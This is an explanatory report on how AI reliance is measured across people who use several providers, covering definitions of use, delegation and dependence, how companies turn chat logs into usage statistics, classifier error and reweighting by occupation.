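# Measuring how much a population relies on AI when people use many providers

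## What reliance on AI means and who can observe it

Reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) can mean how much people and institutions use AI systems, how much work they hand over to them, or how much worse they would do without them. Economists, pollsters, public-health researchers and AI companies all publish estimates of reliance for whole countries. These estimates often disagree, partly because the term covers several quantities and partly because nobody has a complete record. A *provider* (a company that offers an AI service and holds the records of its use) has data only on its own service, and many people use more than one provider.

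### One person's week

Dana, an invented but ordinary AI user, is a data analyst at an insurance company. In one week she has 12 conversations on her phone with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, mostly about recipes and a dispute with her landlord. At work she sends 25 requests to Microsoft Copilot through a licence her employer pays for. She runs 40 Google searches, and 15 of the results pages open with an AI-written summary. She reads some of the summaries and scrolls past the others. On Thursday she gives one instruction to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can carry out a programming job in many steps without waiting for a person at each one. The agent runs for two hours, sends 300 requests to Anthropic's model and produces a script that merges two claims databases. Dana spends ten minutes checking the script.

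OpenAI could report only the 12 phone conversations, and it publishes less than it holds. *Signals individual data*, its public dataset, updated in October 2026, covers individual ChatGPT plans but leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If Dana had done her office work on those products, the dataset would still omit it. Microsoft could report 25 requests from an account that belongs to an insurer. Google has a record that 15 summaries appeared on her screen, which is weak evidence that she read them. Anthropic has a record of 300 requests, and Dana looks like a heavy user or a very light one depending on whether it counts requests or instructions.

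Dana's employer could combine her Copilot and Claude Code data, because both tools run on company accounts. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for measuring AI adoption inside organisations, describes how an employer follows one organisation's people across all its tools, whereas a vendor follows one product across all its customers. But the employer has no data from Dana's own phone. The proposal's method also assumes that a human starts each interaction, which fits the Copilot requests well but the agent's 300 requests badly.

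The phone could show how many minutes the ChatGPT app was open, but not why. If a pollster called, Dana would mention ChatGPT and Copilot, but she might forget the agent and may not think of the search summaries as AI. Only she can describe the whole week or say what she would have done without any of these tools, and she could easily be wrong about the latter.

### Four senses of reliance

*Use* is whether a person had any contact with an AI system in a stated period, such as the past seven days, so Dana and a neighbour who asked a chatbot one question on Tuesday both count as users. *Intensity* is how much a user uses AI, measured in messages, days, tasks or hours. The two need not grow together. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker with results up to November 2026, reports that about a quarter of users use AI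 daily, and that the number of users and how often they use AI follow distinct patterns. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an older example. Between November 2023 and October 2024, the volume of text OpenAI's systems handled grew about 50-fold, while the number of ChatGPT users grew 2.5 to 3 times. Volume per user may therefore have grown as much as 20-fold (50 ÷ 2.5), although longer answers from the models could account for some of that.

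The amount of AI use also depends on how it is measured. Dana's use on Thursday could be counted as one task, ten minutes of her time, two hours of machine time, or 300 requests.

*Delegation* is handing a task or decision to AI instead of doing it with AI's help. Dana delegated the script. She wrote the letter to her landlord herself but asked ChatGPT nine questions about tenancy law, so the letter took more messages than the script even though she delegated less. Participants in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, made a similar distinction between working more efficiently and handing over the learning or deciding itself. Pollsters can ask about delegation directly. In July 2026, the polling company Ipsos (2026) asked working Americans which tasks they give to AI instead of other people, and how much they edit what comes back. The nearest equivalent in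 chat records is OpenAI's category of "doing" messages, in which a user wants an output and not just information. It is a rough proxy, since a request to shorten one sentence also counts as "doing".

*Dependence* is how much worse a person or institution would do if AI became unavailable. As a formula:

dependence = result with AI − result without AI

A copy editor runs every text through a chatbot after reading it herself, 22 working days a month. She catches 98% of errors with the chatbot and 96% without it, so her dependence is 2 percentage points. A café owner uses a chatbot once a month to prepare a payroll tax return, which he never learned to do. He completes all of his returns with AI and none without it, so his dependence is 100 percentage points. The editor uses AI on 22 times as many days, but the café owner depends on it far more, and counting messages or days of use would not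 reveal this.

The result "without AI" depends on exactly what disappears and what can replace it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on operational risk in firms, sorts AI components by how replaceable they are. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or manual process, and irreducible if no workable fallback exists. The same categories can be applied to people. Someone with two chatbots on her phone may depend heavily on AI but very little on either company, because she can switch to the other chatbot.

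Other writers use these words differently, so published findings are easy to misread. In the decision-making experiments that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews, "reliance" means following an AI system's advice, and one common measure is how often people switch their answer to match it. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model Use Among Software Engineers* (2026) defines dependence as building a technology into routine practice, which is closer to intensity as defined above. The scheme for classifying conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is closer to dependence as defined here because it is based on whether a user could function without the AI, though it also covers distress. A finding of high "dependence" may therefore mean that people use AI routinely or that they could not function without it.

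None of the four senses implies harm. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues that handing work to AI can improve performance and that what matters is which abilities a person's role still requires. The café owner may be right never to learn payroll tax, but the official who audits his return needs to understand it.

### The parts of a population figure

A statement such as "7.4% of Americans use ChatGPT every day" is a fraction with conditions attached. The numerator is the number of people who meet the description and the denominator is the number who could have. Epoch AI arrived at that figure for March 2025 as follows:

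160 million daily users worldwide × 15.7% of website visits from the US = 25.1 million

25.1 million ÷ 340 million US residents = 7.4%

The numerator is based on the assumption that Americans make up the same share of users as of website visits. The denominator includes infants. Dividing by the roughly 267 million adults instead gives 9.4%, although teenagers should then be removed from the numerator too.

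Headline figures for AI use also depend on the *period* they cover. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that in November 2025 about 41% of workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at work at all, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily that week.

The *unit* is the thing being counted: an account, a device, a person, a task or a firm. Dana's week involved four accounts (if she was signed in to Google), two devices and one person. Adding up accounts overcounts people who use several services. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services, with information and productivity leading* (2026) put past-week use of any AI service at 50% of US adults in March 2026, but the shares it lists for single services add up to about 85%.

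The effect of the unit is even clearer in data on firms. Allen reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of US firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be true at once. For example, a group of ten firms might have 200 workers in total, with 5 at each of nine firms and 155 at the tenth. If only the large firm adopts AI and 80 of its people use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 40% of workers use it (80 ÷ 200), and about 78% of workers are at a firm that has adopted it (155 ÷ 200). The real surveys also differ in wording and in the kind of AI they cover, but Allen considers the unit and the mix of firms in each sample the most likely main cause of the gaps.

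The last part is *what counts as AI*. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau changed its question to firms from whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether they used it in any business function. Reported adoption in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling. *Embedded AI*, meaning AI inside another product such as a search page or word processor, is even harder to measure because users may not notice it. In late 2024 Gallup (2025) found that 36% of Americans said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, while 99% had used at least one of six common products that contain AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and six in ten read AI summaries in search results, while another 10% were not sure whether they had read one.

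Pollsters can narrow the question by defining its terms. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) first defined "AI service" for interviewees as consumer-facing generative products such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Definitions like this one may be one reason another poll, SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), found 65% past-week use only two months after the Ipsos figure of 50%.

Even the widest definition of use leaves out ambient exposure, in which AI shapes what happens to people whether or not they use it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from personal exposure, in which someone chooses to use an AI tool. For example, an AI system may decide the insurance claim of a man who has never used a chatbot. His insurer may depend heavily on AI even though he doesn't use it.

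### Four instruments and their blind spots

*Provider log analysis* means statistics that a provider computes from its own users' conversations or requests. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each used an AI model to sort between 200,000 and a million conversations by type of work. A comparison in *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that each company studied only its own product. Logs are large and do not depend on users' memory, but they contain no data on non-users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone.

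The companies also decide what to release. "No single company report tells the whole story," the researcher Shayne Longpre told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Longpre co-led the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 conversations that 5,000 consenting users had with 52 different models. This dataset spans providers, but it is far smaller than the companies' own and cannot represent a population. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, reviewed public documentation from 13 organisations and likewise found the public data on AI's impacts scattered and incomplete.

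*Surveys* ask a sample of people about their AI use and can include both users and non-users, across every provider. The answers depend on what each respondent remembers and thinks AI is. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* warns that its results reflect people's own interpretation of their use, and that some may not know they are using AI.

*Telemetry* is activity data that a device, browser, app or network collects automatically. Researchers usually obtain it from a *panel*, a group of people who agree to repeated surveys or tracking. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. According to EMARKETER's *Study reveals web users see AI everywhere online, but few understand it*, 58% of them encountered an AI summary in search results, while 13% visited an AI tool. Telemetry can record embedded AI that people would forget to mention, but only on the devices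 it covers.

*Time diaries* are respondents' accounts of everything they did in one day, in order and with durations. A diary can show what activity the AI use was part of, such as twenty minutes with a chatbot during three hours of report writing. Respondents will rarely record a two-second glance at a search summary, and a one-day diary gives little information about someone who uses AI once a month.

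| | Provider logs | Surveys | Telemetry | Time diaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | Missed | Seen | Seen, if the panel includes them | Seen |
| Other providers | Missed | Seen, if respondents remember them | Seen on tracked devices | Seen, if respondents name them |
| Embedded AI | The provider's own products only | Only what respondents notice | Partly, if the software can recognise it | Mostly missed |
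| Content | Seen in detail | Broad purposes | Usually sites and apps, not the text | The surrounding activity, not the text |
| Time | Time stamps, not the work between messages | Rough estimates | Minutes on screen | Seen, for one day |
| Outcomes | Only what users mention in the chat | Respondents' own judgement | Missed | Mostly missed |

The four instruments are weakest on the bottom row, which is needed to measure dependence. All four collect data while AI is available. To estimate the second term of the formula, the result without AI, a researcher has to find or create a situation in which people go without it.

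### Skill atrophy and gradual disempowerment

Two concerns about AI call for measurements of this kind. The first is *skill atrophy*, the loss of a skill a person once had because they stopped practicing it unaided. Dana could lose her programming skill this way, but the café owner never had any skill in payroll tax to lose. To find out whether Dana's skill is at risk, a researcher would need to know how many scripts she still writes by hand, which Anthropic's records don't show. Some of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* felt their abilities fading, which is a reason to test those abilities but can't replace the test.

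*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people gradually lose influence over society as AI takes over the roles that gave them influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) focuses on whether delegation stays reversible in practice, because an organisation can keep the legal right to switch a system off long after it has lost the staff who could do the work. The number of users is a poor measure of this kind of reliance. If every employee at Dana's insurer used Copilot to polish emails, usage would be 100%, but nobody would have given up much influence. A system that approves claims would barely affect that count, even if no one at the company could take over its work.

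Gaps in the records can also look like changes in use over time. Suppose Dana moves her phone conversations from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini. OpenAI's count for her falls from 12 a week to zero, Google's rises by 12, and her intensity stays the same. A researcher who tested her skills every year but had only OpenAI's usage records would classify her as having stopped using AI, and would take any further decline in her scores as evidence that AI was not the cause.

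## Turning a provider's chat logs into usage statistics

A provider's raw log is a list of messages, each with a time and an account identifier. To produce a statistic such as "14% of conversations are about work", the company's analysts draw a sample, remove personal details, have an AI model label the conversations and count the labels. Four companies have published large studies of this kind. Anthropic's Economic Index covers its Claude models. OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT* in 2025 and now updates the figures in its Signals data. Google's ATLAS (Activity, Task, Landscape, and Adoption Study) covers its Gemini models, and Microsoft researchers studied the company's Copilot chatbot in *Working with AI* (2025).

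### From messages to labels

Analysts first choose which conversations to look at, and the dates can matter as much as the number. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. Those two weeks include the deadline for US tax returns, and the researchers warn that tax questions may have made related occupations more prominent. In Anthropic's data, tax conversations with Claude were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Personal use makes up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so a sample taken only from Monday to Friday would understate personal use, however large it was. Earlier editions of Anthropic's Economic Index each used a seven-day sample, but the company now samples some conversations every day.

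Each company also leaves some accounts out. OpenAI's sample covers only adults. It also excludes people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train models on their data (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). People who are careful about privacy may use ChatGPT differently, and many of them will be missing. OpenAI weights the messages, but only by day, to correct for changes in how its systems logged them. If users sent 4% of a month's messages on the 10th but only 3% of the sample comes from that day, each message sampled from that day counts as 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 messages.

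Software then removes identifying details. Google's filters delete contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information, and its pipeline replaces internal identifiers with random ones that nobody can link back to the logs. Next, a Gemini model summarises each conversation, and the pipeline discards the full text. Suppose Dana, the data analyst from the previous section, asked Gemini about her dispute with her landlord. The summary might record that a tenant asked about notice periods but omit that she was writing the letter herself, and no later step could recover that fact.

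A clustering program groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each cluster. To protect privacy, Google discards any cluster with fewer than 10 users. This also removes rare activities, so the published range of uses is narrower than the real one.

OpenAI labels messages one at a time instead. A model reads a user's latest message, along with the messages before it, and answers fixed questions, such as whether the message is likely to be part of someone's job. The instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. If a beautician asked the second question for a client, the model could easily mislabel it as non-work.

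OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts before releasing them. The noise has to be large enough to hide whether any single message was in the data. In the first version of Signals, one message could appear in at most 21 sets of statistics, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each. Combining those changes with the usual formula for distance gives the most that one message could alter the whole release:

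√(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

OpenAI uses this number to calculate how much noise to add. The noise hardly affects large groups. If it moved a topic's count by 5 messages, the change would be 0.025% for a topic with 20,000 messages, but 10% for a topic with only 50 messages in one US state.

Analysts at all four companies also match conversations to O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation as a set of tasks and activities. This lets economists compare AI use with employment statistics, but a task label does not identify the user's job. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) covers more than 800,000 messages from US users. Of the messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the sender's. The researchers knew the senders' occupations because, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, the senders had stated their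 roles when they signed up for business accounts. Similarly, managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. When a log study reports heavy use by software developers, it has measured how often people ask for help with software development.

Finally, the analysts check the labels. Google's researchers generated artificial conversations about known tasks and counted how often the pipeline identified the right task, compared the model's ratings with human ratings, and asked people whether they approved of the model's labels. Iscenko and colleagues report that the classifiers did at least as well as human experts. But artificial conversations are probably easier to label than real ones, because a model wrote them to fit a category. People may also approve a plausible label that they would not have chosen. For the 2025 ChatGPT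 study, according to a summary by Grounding Page, OpenAI's researchers tested their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This let people check the labels without reading private messages, but the classifiers' accuracy may differ on ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort a percentage:

reported share = true share × proportion of real cases caught + (1 − true share) × proportion of other cases mislabelled

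Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of work conversations but also labels 5% of other conversations as work. If 14% of conversations are really about work, the reported share will be 0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.05 = 16.9%. For an activity that makes up only 1% of conversations, the same error rates give a reported share of 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9%, almost six times the true share. Figures for narrow tasks are therefore less reliable than figures for broad categories, as Iscenko and colleagues caution.

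### Messages, conversations and people

OpenAI's Signals percentages are shares of messages, whereas the other three programmes mostly report shares of conversations. The two can differ a lot. If two of ten conversations are about work, with 12 user messages each, and the other eight are personal, with 3 each, work makes up 20% of the conversations but 50% of the messages (24 of 48).

Work conversations with Gemini tend to be longer than personal ones. This may partly explain why work accounts for 32.2% of ChatGPT messages but only 14% of conversations in Google's chatbot and AI search. The products also differ, and people may ask quick personal questions more often on an AI search page than in a chatbot.

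Neither percentage is a share of people. Iscenko and colleagues apply the 14% to Google's user numbers, which are over 900 million a month for the Gemini app and over 1 billion for AI Mode, its conversational search. They estimate that between 135 million and 260 million people use these products for work. The range is probably wide because many people use both products. The calculation assumes that the 14% of conversations about work come from 14% of users. If one in seven of each user's conversations were about work, the share of conversations would still be about 14%, but all of the users would be using AI for work.

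Automated requests make the unit even harder to interpret. A company's software can send requests directly to a model through an *API* (application programming interface). In its statistics on occupations and tasks, ATLAS gives an API interaction the same weight as a conversation in the app, although the interaction may be one small step in an automated process.

### The four programmes compared

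| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI's ChatGPT data | Google ATLAS | Microsoft's Copilot study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces covered | Claude chat, Cowork (an agent for office tasks), Claude Code, Anthropic's own API | ChatGPT on individual plans | Gemini app, AI Mode, unpaid Gemini API | The free Copilot chatbot, then part of Bing |
| Sample | A slice of each day's conversations, plus a linked survey of about 9,700 users | 2025 paper: about 1.1 million conversations. Signals: 1 million messages a month | 14.7 million interactions | 200,000 conversations |
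| Period | Spring 2026 in the newest report | 2025 paper: May 2024 to mid-2025. Signals: July 2024 to September 2026 | 6 to 19 April 2026 | January to September 2024 |
| Main unit | Conversation or session | Message | Conversation, grouped into clusters | Conversation |
| Headline finding | 93% of chat and Cowork conversations produce an identifiable output, most often an explanation | Work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of messages | 14% of conversations concern work | In 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action are different work activities |

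The work share of ChatGPT messages fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, but the number of work messages may have risen. If the total number of messages tripled over that period, work messages would have gone from 51.6 out of every 100 at the start to 96.6 out of 300 at the end, a rise of 87%. This makes the fall in share easy to misread. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), which covered an earlier release with data up to December 2025, described it as a shift towards personal tasks.

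Some work has also moved to products that the data leave out. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Within OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced business use of ChatGPT. Rijo's finding that programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of individual ChatGPT messages is consistent with this explanation. A programmer who switches to Codex lowers the work share in Signals even if she gives AI more work than before.

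The 2025 paper is also hard to compare with the newer data. It put personal use above 70% of messages by June 2025, while the Signals figure for September 2026 is 67.8%. Work use may have recovered slightly, or the two samples may differ. Researchers measuring a trend should therefore take every month's figure from the same release.

Signals also shows which work activities people use ChatGPT for. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of US work messages in the first quarter of 2026. Because this is a share of messages, it doesn't measure how many of their decisions people leave to ChatGPT.

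ATLAS combines data from three Google products, but it too omits many of the company's AI products, including Google Workspace (office software with over 3 billion users), Google Translate (over 1 billion), AI Overviews (the search summaries that Dana scrolled past, with over 2.5 billion), and the coding tool Antigravity. It also has no information on the content of paid API requests, which include use by large companies through Google Cloud. The 14% work share covers only the Gemini app and AI Mode. In the API data that Google could classify, 98.8% of use was for work.

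Iscenko and colleagues also measured how many of each occupation's tasks people bring to Gemini. They counted a task if at least 25 users worldwide had asked for help with it. In the median occupation with any AI use, 21% of tasks met this threshold, which would be 4 tasks in an occupation with 19. A typical worker in that occupation may still use AI for only one task or none, because a different group of 25 people could have asked about each of the four tasks.

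The 21% also depends on the threshold and the size of the sample. A task with 24 users counts as untouched, but it might reach the threshold if Google sampled for another week. In Anthropic's first study, 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and the share was 49% when Anthropic combined several reports. Some of that increase may be real growth in use, but combining reports can only add tasks to the list. The corresponding share in ATLAS is about 30%. The median of 21% excludes the 29% of occupations in which no task reached the threshold, and including them would lower it.

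In ATLAS, Google found AI use in 68% of occupations, which together employ about 88% of US workers. But an occupation counts if it has just 50 users worldwide, so the share of US workers who use Gemini themselves could be far smaller than 88%.

### How logs measure delegation

Anthropic sorts conversations into *automation*, in which Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user, and *augmentation*, in which the user and Claude work on it together. Automation has two forms. In a directive conversation, the user gives an instruction such as "translate this document" and takes the result. In a feedback loop, the user comes back with corrections, such as asking Claude to make an email it has edited more casual.

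A separate rating measures how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). It is one of the "primitives" that Anthropic (2026) introduced in January, which are measures obtained by having Claude answer the same questions about each conversation. A conversation that counts as automation can have a lower autonomy rating than one in which the user stays involved. For example, a one-line translation request counts as automation, but its autonomy rating is low because the original text largely determines the answer. Building a website leaves Claude far more choices, even if the user comments at every stage. The automation label might therefore matter most to an analyst studying how people lose practice, while the autonomy rating would be more useful for studying who makes decisions.

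Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on the autonomy rating, on average, than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of this gap (0.25 points) arises because people delegate more of the same kind of task, and the rest because they ask for different things. When people produce a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt.

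The choice of model explains only part of the gap. Claude Code sessions are more likely to use Opus, Anthropic's more capable model line, but a gap of 0.26 points remains among conversations using the smaller Sonnet. Log studies that leave out coding agents, as ATLAS and OpenAI's individual data do, therefore probably understate delegation across a provider's products.

Google sorts work conversations into five classes of intent:

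- *Task automation*: the user wants the AI to carry out the core task, or a major part of it, from start to finish.
- *Partial drafting and generation*: the AI produces a substantial draft or component that still needs work.
- *Review and refinement*: the AI checks or edits something a person made.
- *Ideation and strategy*: the AI acts as a thinking partner.
- *Information retrieval and learning*: the user wants facts or instructions.

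By this scheme, users aim to automate a task in fewer than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as testing a hypothesis, and in more than a quarter of those about routine cognitive work, which follows fixed rules.

OpenAI's categories are broader. Users seek information or advice in "asking" messages, request an output in "doing" messages, and do neither in "expressing" messages. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that nearly half of messages in the 2025 study were asking and 40% were doing.

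Microsoft's researchers gave each conversation two sets of labels, one for what the user was trying to achieve and one for what Copilot did. If a mechanic asks how to test a car battery, the user's goal is labeled as testing equipment and Copilot's action as teaching. In 40% of conversations the two sets had no activity in common, which suggests that Copilot was often helping with a task the user still had to do.

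### Whether the delegation labels are comparable

The published definitions can be tested by applying them to the same requests:

| Request | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A translator asks for a finished translation | Automation | Task automation | Doing |
| A manager has a chatbot edit her email, then asks for a more casual tone | Automation | Review and refinement | Doing |
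| An accountant asks for a draft tax letter and adds the figures himself | Probably automation | Partial drafting and generation | Doing |
| A mechanic asks what an error code means | Augmentation | Information retrieval and learning | Asking |

Suppose that 100 conversations consist of 8 like the translator's, 20 like the manager's, 17 like the accountant's and 55 like the mechanic's. Then 45% are automation under Anthropic's definition (8 + 20 + 17), but only 8% are under Google's. The published figures differ by about as much. Iscenko and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which 45% of conversations were automation, compared with Google's figure of under 10% for non-routine cognitive work. Claude's users may really delegate more, since many are programmers, but the definitions alone could produce a gap of this size.

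Google's label also depends on the official task the pipeline matches to a conversation. A finished translation completes a translator's task but only part of the task of a salesperson preparing an offer to a foreign customer. The same request could therefore count as task automation for the translator and partial drafting for the salesperson.

Google labels whole clusters of conversations, whereas Anthropic labels each conversation. Suppose there were ten clusters of 100 conversations, each with 70 requests for a partial draft and 30 for a finished task. Labelling each conversation would give 30% automation. If a model instead gave each cluster the label that fits most of its conversations, all ten would be labelled partial drafting and measured automation would fall to zero. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster may contain several intents and call their classification preliminary.

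Researchers cannot use these percentages to rank companies by how much their users delegate. The percentages are more useful for comparing products or periods within one company, provided the definitions and the classifier stay the same. To compare companies, researchers would need to run the same classifier on individual conversations from each.

### What logs leave out about their own users

A chat log doesn't record what happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic's records would include Dana's finished script, but not whether her ten minutes of checking turned up a mistake or whether her team ever ran it. One of Anthropic's primitives rates how successful Claude was, but Claude produces that rating from the transcript, so a user who thanks the chatbot and then throws the draft away would probably count as a success. Iscenko and colleagues likewise warn that a completed conversation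 does not prove that the user achieved a goal or saved time.

Logs also provide little evidence of whether a person could have done the task alone. For example, two people might request the same translation, one because they are short of time, though fluent in both languages, and the other because they can't read the original. Both conversations would get the same automation label and autonomy rating, even though only the second person depends on AI (or some other translator).

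A provider's logs also leave out what people do elsewhere. Someone who produces a blog post with a single prompt in Claude Code may appear to have delegated all the work, but they could have spent the morning outlining it by hand or developed the outline with ChatGPT. For the same reason, Iscenko and colleagues could not determine how much of a larger piece of work AI was doing.

Anthropic has tried to fill some of these gaps by asking users. Its Economic Index Survey, which began in April 2026, linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their Claude use between mid-May and early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five. These are small samples for describing an individual. Someone who automates 40% of her sessions has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of showing no automation in a sample of five, though almost no chance in a sample of 20.

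In the survey, 68% of respondents reported that they learn more with AI, and people who delegated heavily were about as likely to report this as those who did not. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill. People can learn more about a subject while getting worse at doing the work unaided. The usage data linked to the survey also covers only Claude, so a respondent who appears to delegate little may be delegating most of their work to another company's agent.

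## Correcting chat logs for who uses each provider

Programmers use Claude far more than cooks do, so they are overrepresented in statistics from Claude's logs. An analyst who knows how each occupation's share of the log compares with its share of the workforce can correct for this by *reweighting*, which means counting observations from overrepresented occupations less and those from underrepresented occupations more. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tried this with data from Anthropic and Microsoft and measured how much the results changed.

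### The representation ratio

Yin and Ogut start by comparing each occupation's place in the log with its place in the workforce:

representation ratio = share of conversations ÷ share of employment

An occupation with a ratio of 1 is as common in the log as in the workforce. In the Claude data for February 2026, computing and mathematical occupations account for 32.3% of conversations in the consumer app but 3.4% of US jobs, so their ratio is 32.3 ÷ 3.4 = 9.5. For food preparation and serving, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 8.8 = 0.08.

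| Occupation group | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude conversations | Ratio | Workers who use generative AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 47.9% |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 31.0% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 33.5% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 45.2% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 11.9% |
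| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 20.4% |

The last column comes from a national survey of workers in December 2024. The survey had too few respondents in food preparation and in transportation, so the figures for those occupations are averages for all personal service jobs and all manual jobs, respectively.

Yin and Ogut report that the highest and lowest ratios among 22 broad occupation groups differ by a factor of 72, but their table implies a factor of about 119 between computing and food preparation and about 420 between computing and transportation. Transportation's share is rounded to 0.2%, but even if it were 0.25%, the factor would be about 340. The text also lists business and financial occupations as overrepresented, although the table gives them 4.8% of consumer conversations and 6.7% of jobs. These discrepancies don't change the general finding that the log is very unlike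 the workforce, but they make 72 unsuitable as a correction factor.

A more basic problem is that the ratio, which Yin and Ogut interpret as a measure of who uses a provider, also depends on what those people ask for. Managers were almost as likely as computing workers to use AI at work, yet management has a ratio of only 0.6. One likely reason is that a conversation's "occupation" comes from its task label, so if a manager asks Claude to write a script, the conversation counts towards computing. Anthropic's user survey found the same mismatch between managers and management tasks.

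The ratio also includes real differences in AI use. Computing workers were about four times as likely as personal service workers to use AI at work (47.9 ÷ 11.9). Some of the gap between programmers and cooks in Claude's logs therefore exists because programmers use more AI of every kind, and setting every ratio to 1 would remove this difference too.

### Changing only the provider

Yin and Ogut used *exposure scores* to test whether the skew matters in practice. These scores estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with, and economists use them to study whether exposed occupations lose jobs. Some recent scores draw on chat logs. For example, the Anthropic researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built a score that combines ratings of how well AI can do each task with how often the task appears in Claude conversations.

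Yin and Ogut used 2015 to 2024 records for 13.1 million people aged 16 to 64 from the American Community Survey, a US government household survey. They compared how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with high and low exposure scores. Then they repeated the comparison with scores based on different releases of Claude data, business use of Anthropic's API, and use of Microsoft's Copilot.

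With the earliest Claude data, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure (a typical difference between occupations) was associated with employment 0.116 percentage points lower. With the latest Claude data, the figure was 0.222 points. The survey and method were the same, so a researcher who chose the later log would report an effect of AI on jobs 1.9 times as large.

Yin and Ogut describe the 1.9 as the range across ten scores, but it covers only the eight they had not reweighted. With the other two included, the largest estimate is 22 times the smallest (0.222 ÷ 0.010). Some of the variation could be due to chance. In a formal test, the scores differed clearly in their estimated effects on wages and labour-force participation, but the result for employment fell just short of the usual threshold. The scores also cover different sets of occupations, so changing the score changed some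 of the people in the calculation, and the number of usable records ranged from 8.6 million to 12.3 million.

Yin and Ogut used two sets of Claude logs from the same company. When they put consumer conversations into the composite score, higher exposure went with lower employment, by 0.08 to 0.10 points. When they used business API requests instead, higher exposure went with higher employment, by 0.02 to 0.06 points, though none of these positive estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. They attribute the change of sign to the different users, since the model and the labelling method were the same. But in the main comparison, which uses each set of conversation shares directly instead of through the composite, the consumer and API estimates are all negative. API logs also contain many automated requests, so the two channels differ in how people use Claude as well as in who uses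 it.

Trends are just as sensitive. When the score is each occupation's share of conversations, the estimated fall in employment grows from 0.12 points with the December 2024 Claude data to 0.22 points with the February 2026 data. When the same shares go into the composite score, the estimated fall shrinks from 0.11 to 0.08 points. Yin and Ogut attribute much of the movement to changes in who was using Claude, but they give conflicting figures for the largest group, computing. Its share of conversations rises from 28% to 32% over the period in their text but falls from 37% to 32% in an appendix table.

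### What reweighting can correct

Suppose, for example, that computing workers make up 10% of a country's workforce but 50% of the workers in a provider's log. In one week, 60% of the computing workers in the log and 20% of the other workers delegated a task to AI.

Without reweighting: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

With reweighting: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

This is the same as counting each computing worker 0.2 times (10 ÷ 50) and everyone else 1.8 times (90 ÷ 50). The result is an estimate for a group of users with the same mix of occupations as the workforce. It still leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of computing workers and 30% of other workers used AI that week, and that users of other providers delegate as often as users of this one. Then the share of all workers who delegated a task is:

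0.1 × 70% × 60% + 0.9 × 30% × 20% = 9.6%

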